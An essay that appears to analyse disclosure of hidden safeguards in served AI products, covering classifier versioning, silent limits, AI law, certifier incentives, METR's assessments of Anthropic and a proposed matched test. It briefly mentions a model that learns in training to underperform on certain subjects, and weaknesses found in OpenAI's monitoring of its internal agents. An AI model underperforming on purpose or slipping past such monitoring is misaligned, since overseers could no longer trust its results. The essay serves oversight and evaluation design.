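To reproduce a benchmark score for a served system, a tester needs to know which versions of the model and the safeguards were used. Without the safeguard version, the tester can't tell whether a changed score comes from an updated classifier or from a mistake. Mercor could explain the 10-point drop in Fable's programming score between June and July because it knew that Anthropic had added a classifier.

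Anthropic dates its current biology classifier to August 6, 2026, but gives no date for the cybersecurity or AI development classifiers. The sample responses in its developer guide also have no field for a classifier version. The cloud services were due to get the August update later, and without that field their customers couldn't have told from a response which biology classifier had scored their request.

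A version label in every response would fix this at little risk. The label could be a meaningless string such as "bio-7", which would show that the classifier had changed but not how. An attacker would know when to retry old jailbreaks, but could already find that out by trying them every day.

### Whether any silent limit exists

A silent limit involves no refusal and no change of model, so none of the other five disclosures would reveal it. The company has to disclose it separately.

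Anthropic disclosed a silent limit in Fable 5's original system card. Since replacing that limit with a visible fallback, it has made promises only about fallbacks. Anthropic writes on its help page for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 that "all fallbacks are transparent", but the June launch announcement made a similar promise while a silent limit was operating. OpenAI's promise for GPT-5.6 in Codex likewise covers switching models as part of one safety check. There is no sign that either company currently uses a silent limit, but neither company's promise rules one out.

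A better statement would cover any change to an answer, whatever the method. For example, a company could declare that no safeguard in a product weakens answers to selected requests without telling the user, and list any exceptions by subject. This would exclude ordinary training, which affects everyone who asks the same question. It would include hidden instructions, steering and extra trained weights when they act only on flagged requests.

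Outsiders couldn't confirm such a statement by testing, but it would be definite enough that an employee who knew of a silent limit could contradict it, and customers who had relied on it could sue if it proved false. Unraveling could begin once some companies had made the statement and buyers started asking why others hadn't.

If a silent limit does exist, the people it targets will learn of it from the statement. Describing what triggers the limit would let a rival avoid it, but naming only its subject reveals much less.

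### Publishing later, in totals or in private

Where publishing a full report at launch would weaken a safeguard, the simplest approach is to delay it. An old classifier's error rates are much less useful to attackers once a new one has replaced it. The company can publish a cryptographic hash of the full report on launch day and release the report six months later, as Anthropic does with unpatched software flaws, to show that it hasn't changed the figures. This wouldn't help customers deciding what to buy in the first six months, but a company has more reason to report accurate figures if it expects people to check them later.

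Aggregate figures work better for disclosing rates. Every three months, a company could report the rate for each broad subject in bands, such as under 1%, 1% to 10% and over 10%. The bands would be too coarse for anyone to map a classifier's boundary, but a biologist could still tell from them that Fable is the wrong product. Anthropic's original estimate that a silent limit affected 0.03% of traffic was a disclosure of this kind. It would have been more useful if it had included the unit, the period and the share for AI companies, where the limit was concentrated.

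A developer could give a regulator the most sensitive details in confidence, such as a classifier's exact rules or the dangerous tasks it misses. The public would then have to trust the regulator's judgment, and a wrongly flagged user still wouldn't know about the limit. Confidential disclosure therefore works better for the details of a safeguard than for the fact that it exists.

Requiring disclosure can discourage measurement. Dranove and Jin cite research showing that sellers who must publish everything they find may look for less. A drug company, for instance, might run fewer studies of side effects. An AI company that had to publish every false-alarm rate it measured might stop measuring the embarrassing ones. A rule avoids this problem if it fixes the list of measurements in advance and requires all of them, whatever the results.

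### What the law requires

None of the main AI laws in the EU, California or New York expressly requires a company to tell users which model answered them or that a safeguard weakened an answer. Their disclosure rules are mostly about large-scale risks, and regulators receive much of the information.

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date, including test results, and to give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Providers must also give businesses that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations, which arguably include silent limits. But this duty covers the model, and a company could argue that a safeguard placed around the model isn't part of it. Ordinary users get less information, because Article 50 requires companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI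 system, but not which one.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the AI Office a report on each model that could pose systemic risks, meaning harm on a very large scale. They must update the report if they have reason to think that a change has seriously undermined their case for accepting those risks. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove details that would weaken a safeguard. A change that made a classifier much easier to defeat could require an updated report, but a silent limit that only made answers worse probably wouldn't.

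California's law requires more public disclosure. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature says it intends to create more transparency. According to an analysis prepared for the Legislature, a developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the report's contents as the model's capabilities and intended uses, the results of risk assessments, any third-party evaluations and the measures taken to reduce risk.

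Whether a developer must publish a new report depends partly on what counts as a substantial modification. Under the statute, large developers explain in their published frameworks how they decide this. Retraining a separate classifier may not count as modifying the model at all, so a company could probably make a change like Anthropic's August update without a new report. The statute also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it may not cover every well-known model.

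SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This could apply to a company that exaggerated how well its safeguards prevent biological attacks, but not to one that secretly gave programmers a cheaper model, because that has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Developers can redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The same approach would suit silent limits, since a company could disclose that a limit exists without explaining how it works.

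New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, under an agreement that brought it close to California's law and set it to take effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. A fallback or a weakened answer isn't normally a safety incident, so the act adds little that would help outsiders check capability claims.

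The general US ban on deceptive practices, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, comes closest to covering a hidden change, and it applies to AI companies. Under the Commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Selling access to one model and secretly answering with a cheaper one would fit this definition well.

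Fable's original silent limit is a harder case, because Anthropic disclosed it on page 13 of the system card. Under the policy statement, accurate information in the fine print may not correct a misleading headline. A customer could argue that the announcement implied Fable never secretly weakened an answer, because it promised notices and claimed full performance in sessions without a fallback. Anthropic could reply that the limit affected very few people and that the card described it plainly.

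Section 5 doesn't require companies to publish fallback rates, classifier dates or paired benchmark scores. It also can be enforced only after someone has discovered the deception, and a well-hidden safeguard prevents that discovery.

Under the EU's 2019 directive on digital content, a company that changes a consumer's service during a contract, beyond what is needed to keep it as promised, must have a valid reason in the contract and clearly inform the consumer. A silent limit added to an existing subscription might count as such a change. But Fable's limit was there from the first day, so a customer who subscribed to use Fable would have had trouble showing that anything had changed. The directive doesn't protect businesses that use the API, because they aren't consumers.

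## Third-party testing and the incentives of testers

A company that publishes its fallback rates, classifier dates and paired scores is still reporting on itself. Buyers who don't want to rely on the company's own reports need a certifier, a third party that tests a product and reports on it to people who can't test it themselves. Certifiers also have interests, which depend largely on who pays them and who controls their access.

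### Why a certifier may reveal very little

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Alessandro Lizzeri, 1999) analyzes a monopoly certifier that announces a fee for sellers and a rule for what it will disclose. Each seller knows the quality of its own product and decides whether to pay. The certifier then learns the quality of each paying seller's product and discloses what its rule requires. Buyers know the rule and bid for the products.

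Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and a product is worth its quality in dollars. If the certifier discloses exact quality, it earns the most by charging $25. A seller with a quality of 50 then gets $25 whether or not it buys a certificate. With a certificate, it sells its product for $50 and pays the $25 fee. Without one, it sells for $25, because buyers assume the quality is between 0 and 50 and pay the average. Only the better half of sellers buy certificates, so the certifier earns an average of $12.50 across all sellers.

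Now suppose the certifier discloses only that a seller has paid. If every seller pays, buyers learn nothing about quality from a certificate, so they offer $50, the average value of all the products. Because buyers assume that a product without a certificate is the worst one, worth nothing, even the seller of the worst product is willing to pay almost $50 for a certificate. The certifier earns about four times as much as before.

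If some products are worth less than nothing, the certifier in Lizzeri's model does best by revealing only whether a product meets a minimum standard. An AI company gives buyers about as much information when it says its model passed an outside safety review but publishes no scores.

The result rests on strong assumptions. The certifier has no competitors or testing costs, makes no mistakes and always follows its rule. Buyers also assume the worst about any seller without a certificate, although experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin found that people are often less suspicious. Lizzeri showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. The model is therefore a poor predictor of how AI testers will behave, but it shows that a certifier can earn more by withholding information from buyers.

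### Shopping for a good rating

In *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro studied rating agencies that can lie, unlike Lizzeri's certifier, which never lies. They wanted to explain why so many top-rated investments had collapsed in 2007 and 2008.

In one model of credit ratings, an agency has imperfect information about whether an investment is good. It offers the issuer a rating, and the issuer pays only if it decides to use it. Some investors take ratings at face value, while others allow for the agency's incentives. The agency inflates a rating when the fee is worth more than the reputation it expects to lose. It is therefore more likely to inflate ratings when many investors take them at face value or when failures are rare.

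A second credit rating agency can make the market less efficient, because the issuer can buy only the better rating. AI companies could choose among safeguard test reports in the same way. Suppose five honest testers each have an independent 20% chance of mistakenly approving a weak safeguard. A company that hires all five and publishes only the most favorable report has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of publishing a mistaken approval.

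Competition between raters helps in Lizzeri's model but can hurt in this one, mainly because the issuer here can hide a rating it dislikes. A second tester of an AI model is therefore most useful if both testers' reports are published regardless of their findings. Paying testers in advance removes the reward for a favorable verdict, but a company can still hide an unfavorable one.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

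A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the firms they audit. Factories likely to pollute heavily had to submit a yearly audit by a private auditor, whom they chose and paid. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to try a different system for two years, and published the results in 2013 in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

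The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose 233 for the new system and left the others under the old one. The new system made several changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

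Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). The independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

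Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The average effect was modest, but it came from changing the auditors' incentives without changing the pollution limits.

The researchers changed assignment, payment and checking together, so the experiment can't show how much any one of them would achieve alone. The plants also had reason to fear a regulator, whereas an AI company might face only angry customers if an outside tester found a hidden safeguard in its product. Gujarat had many firms that could measure chimney emissions, but few organizations can test a frontier AI model, so there would be few testers to assign at random.

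### Who tests AI companies, and on what terms

METR, the nonprofit that tested a snapshot of Mythos 5 before its launch, now has six employees in Anthropic's offices. They can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

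Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to examine this material and report their conclusions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception), Transluce (a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems) and Goodfire (a company that studies how models work internally).

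Government institutes have public funding but often still need a company's cooperation. The UK AISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch because Anthropic gave it access. The EU's AI Office has a stronger position because the AI Act lets it require access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | UK AISI | Benchmarkers with ordinary accounts |
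|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools, similar to Anthropic's risk teams | Within a scope agreed with OpenAI | Pre-release models and safeguards, by agreement | The served system |
| Payment | None, but free tokens | METR takes none | Public money | They usually pay for their own usage |
| Freedom to publish | Yes, with no company veto | Yes, but OpenAI can request delays | It publishes some results, and companies report others | Yes |
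| Power to redact | Anthropic, within set categories | OpenAI, for confidential information | Depends on the agreement | Nobody |

Testers with more access have less control over what they publish. Benchmarkers can publish anything they find, but they can't compare Fable with the underlying model. METR's staff may be able to make that comparison, but Anthropic could redact some details.

METR takes no payment from AI companies, so it can't lose a fee for an unfavorable evaluation the way a rating agency can for a bad rating. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could also afford to do without free tokens. But it still needs developers to give it access to unreleased models. On its page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR lists 15 reports on model evaluations, 12 of them partnerships with developers.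 The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers whose model weights anyone can download.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small and not meaningfully independent, and because Anthropic can revoke its access. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

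The point about revocable access is hard to dispute. Anthropic compares the arrangement to examiners who work inside a bank, but a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. METR's November reports on Anthropic are some evidence against the broader charge, because they were unwelcome in at least one respect.

### What METR found, and what it had to leave out

On November 5, 2026, METR published two reports on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

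METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. Its evidence included a combined index of benchmark scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, that estimate fell to 1.4. METR also guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%.

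Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind these conclusions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what was slowing the research down.

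Anthropic had a plausible reason to keep a list of its most productive research methods private. Competitors would find it valuable, and anyone worried about a race between AI companies might also prefer that it not be published. But the public got a coarse verdict without most of the evidence, much like the buyers in Lizzeri's model, though for a different reason, since METR wanted to publish more and earned nothing by withholding it.

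METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. This was valuable because readers would otherwise have mistaken the published evidence for the whole case. Such disclosures also let readers compare assessments. After METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had redacted, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said none of it affected the conclusions. In *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that no further redactions had mattered to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. The November assessment therefore required the public to take an unusual amount on trust.

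The six METR employees now work under terms that sound narrower, because Anthropic can redact only within set categories. Those terms might not have changed the November report much, because Anthropic lists compute and training details as examples of commercially sensitive information, and an assessment of research speed depends heavily on both.

A developer can also withdraw a topic from a tester's review. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also disclosed this, and that Anthropic had offered a job to one member of the team. The team member declined, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies, which for an unpaid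 tester is the closest equivalent to a fee.

### The August risk report

METR's second report compared what Anthropic told the public in August about whether AI had doubled the speed of its research with what it had written privately on the same question. When Anthropic explained in June why Mythos 5 was below the company's threshold for automated AI research, it said AI had not doubled its research speed.

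*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private reports. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private report, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

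The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", may have been literally true, but it covers both 1.3 and 1.97, and a reader would worry much more about 1.97 if the threshold is 2. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" at the time.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low. It disagreed about the early warning threshold, which it thought the models might plausibly have crossed already.

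METR found this gap between the two versions because it could read the private report. Outsiders could not have found it, however many requests they sent to Fable. METR's criticism can also lead to corrections. In May, METR judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It then wrote an updated review that accounted for Anthropic's planned changes. For that work, METR had seen five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

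### The dismissals at OpenAI

Testers inside a company also depend on what its employees will tell them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust." The Associated Press covered the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

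The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders don't have the messages or the investigation's findings, so they can't tell who is right. Both accounts could also be true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while discussing a genuine safety concern with an evaluator.

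Whichever account is accurate, other employees who aren't sure what they can tell METR have a reason to say less, and METR wouldn't know what it missed. A written list of what staff may share, agreed before an assessment begins, would reduce that uncertainty. It would also make a later dispute easier to settle, because the company would have to identify the rule it says an employee broke.

### A matched test

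None of these arrangements clearly includes a check for hidden safeguards in the product that customers buy. To test for them, an evaluator would give the same tasks to the served system and the underlying model, then look for subjects in which customers get worse answers without being told.

A tester worried about a silent limit on AI development could choose a set of tasks in that subject and a comparison set in ordinary programming, both graded automatically by software. The tester would use the same tools and settings for both versions of the model. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, warned that the software around a weaker model can let it outperform a stronger one.

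The order of the steps matters:

1. The tester registers the question, the number of tasks and the method of analysis in public.
2. The tester runs the tasks on the served system through ordinary accounts and records every refusal and fallback.
3. The tester publishes a cryptographic hash of the answers.
4. The tester runs the same tasks on the underlying model, with the developer's help.

If the developer saw the tasks first, it could recognize them when they arrived from a customer's account and switch off the safeguard. Running the tasks on the served system before showing them to the developer prevents this.

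The developer would have to agree in advance to let the tester use undisclosed accounts, since testing might otherwise break its terms of service. The tester would pay for them like any customer, just as the researchers who exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating measured cars on the road. Several accounts would be better than one, because both Anthropic and OpenAI can consider an account's history. If a tester spread 1,860 tasks over 20 accounts, each account would send 93, which the tester could mix with everyday requests over several weeks.

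Before comparing the answers, the tester should remove every task with a visible refusal or fallback, including from the underlying model's results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded fallbacks in a separate log event, so a tester who saved only the answers would have missed them.

The result is a difference between two differences:

effect = (served − underlying, on AI development) − (served − underlying, on ordinary programming)

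Suppose the served system scores 75% on AI development and 81% on ordinary programming, while the underlying model scores 80% and 82%. The effect is −5 − (−1) = −4 points. Subtracting the one-point difference on ordinary programming, the comparison set, accounts for what might come from something harmless, such as a system prompt that applies to every request.

If the two versions get different results on about 15% of tasks in each subject, the number of tasks needed to detect a 5-point effect is:

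*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1475 + 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 930 per subject

The terms 0.1475 and 0.15 are the variances of the paired results in the two subjects. The required number of tasks is about twice the 470 needed for a single paired comparison, because the comparison set adds its own random variation.

### Repeating the test

The tester should repeat the test after each announced classifier change, and also on random dates to catch changes that the company doesn't announce or notice. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month classifier gap that it had not noticed earlier. Testing only before a launch can't catch such problems. In 2025, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that outside testers of its o3 model had received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.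 Testing those versions could not show whether OpenAI changed a safeguard later.

Repeating a test would also show whether a company had fixed a problem. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, OpenAI said it had patched the ones that affected its live systems. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not verified this.

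Each repeat of a test is another chance for a false alarm. With a 5% false-alarm rate per round, five rounds have a 23% chance of producing at least one false alarm. If the tester has to confirm any positive result with a new set of tasks before reporting a hidden safeguard, the chance of a false report falls to about 1%.

### Rights to publish

The tester and the company should agree on the terms of publication before anyone knows the result. Whatever the result, the tester would publish the size of the effect, the number of tasks and the verdict. The company would have two weeks to point out errors and request redactions, but only to protect customers' data or details that would help someone get around a safeguard. An arbitrator chosen in advance would settle disagreements, whereas Anthropic interprets the redaction categories itself in its arrangement with METR.

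These terms should be easier for a company to accept than METR's November assessment was. A score difference on programming tasks reveals little about how the company trains its models, so the company would have a weaker case for redacting it.

The Gujarat experiment suggests that AI companies could pay for testing through a common fund, with an independent body assigning testers at random and having a second tester repeat some of the tasks. Sarantinos proposes a stricter rule in which sellers never pay for their grades and the certifier earns money by reselling model access to buyers. Such a reseller could hide test questions among its customers' requests. If tests made up 0.05% of a million daily requests, it could send 500 test questions a day. But it would still need a company's cooperation to test the underlying model.

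### What it would cost and what it would miss

These figures are rough assumptions for one developer's product, tested five times in a year:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model usage | 3,720 runs per round at $5 each | $93,000 |
| Task design | 3,000 hours of expert work at $100 an hour | $300,000 |
| Testing and analysis | Two staff at $250,000 each | $500,000 |
| Total | | $893,000 |

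The 3,720 runs come from 930 tasks in each of two subjects, with both versions attempting every task. Visible fallbacks would raise the cost because the tester would need extra tasks to replace those lost. If a third of the AI development tasks fell back, the tester would need about 1,400 in that subject to end up with 930. Even so, most of the money goes to people, and the total is a little over 1% of what METR raised in six months. The developer's cooperation would probably be harder to get than the funding.

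The test would probably miss a limit that acts very rarely. If a limit affected one in 10,000 requests in the chosen subject, 930 tasks would have a 9% chance of triggering it. The test would also miss a limit on a subject the tester didn't include, or one aimed at particular customers. Anthropic expected its original silent limit to affect fewer than 0.1% of organizations, and a new account with no history of building AI models might not resemble those organizations.

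A dishonest developer could also provide a weakened version of the underlying model, which would make the served system look normal by comparison. Testers inside the company could help prevent this by checking which weights were running, as could attestation. Neither would help if the model itself had learned in training to perform worse on certain subjects, because both versions would share the weakness.

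This method doesn't suit some subjects. A tester can't send hundreds of requests about biological weapons from ordinary accounts without getting the accounts banned, and the answers shouldn't be stored there anyway. The test also measures only what customers lose to a hidden safeguard. It can't show how well a safeguard resists jailbreaks or cover models that a company uses only internally.

### Protecting the questions and the customers

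Anthropic keeps testers' questions to Fable for 30 days, which is why the ARC Prize Foundation withheld its private puzzles. A matched test can avoid this problem by using each question only once. Sarantinos suggests software that generates new tasks from a secret starting number, or seed. The tester could publish how the software works without revealing the seed, then use new seeds in the next round. This method suits programming problems better than legal or scientific questions, which are harder to generate and grade automatically.

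New questions must be as difficult as the old ones, or scores could change between rounds because the questions got harder or easier. Comparing the two versions of the model within a round is more reliable because both get the same questions.

Testers have to protect the seeds and the list of ordinary accounts from outsiders as well as from AI companies. In August 2026, METR disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models, and that in May they had probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. A tester could treat the seeds and the account list in the same way.

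The matched test uses no customer data, because every conversation belongs to the tester. But checking a company's published fallback rate requires records of what real customers asked. The tester could write a program that counts fallbacks by subject, and the company could run it on its own servers while the tester's staff watched. Only the totals would leave the servers, and the program could withhold any total based on fewer than, say, 100 customers. The tester could then check the count by looking for its own accounts' fallbacks in the records, since the company wouldn't know which accounts were the tester's.
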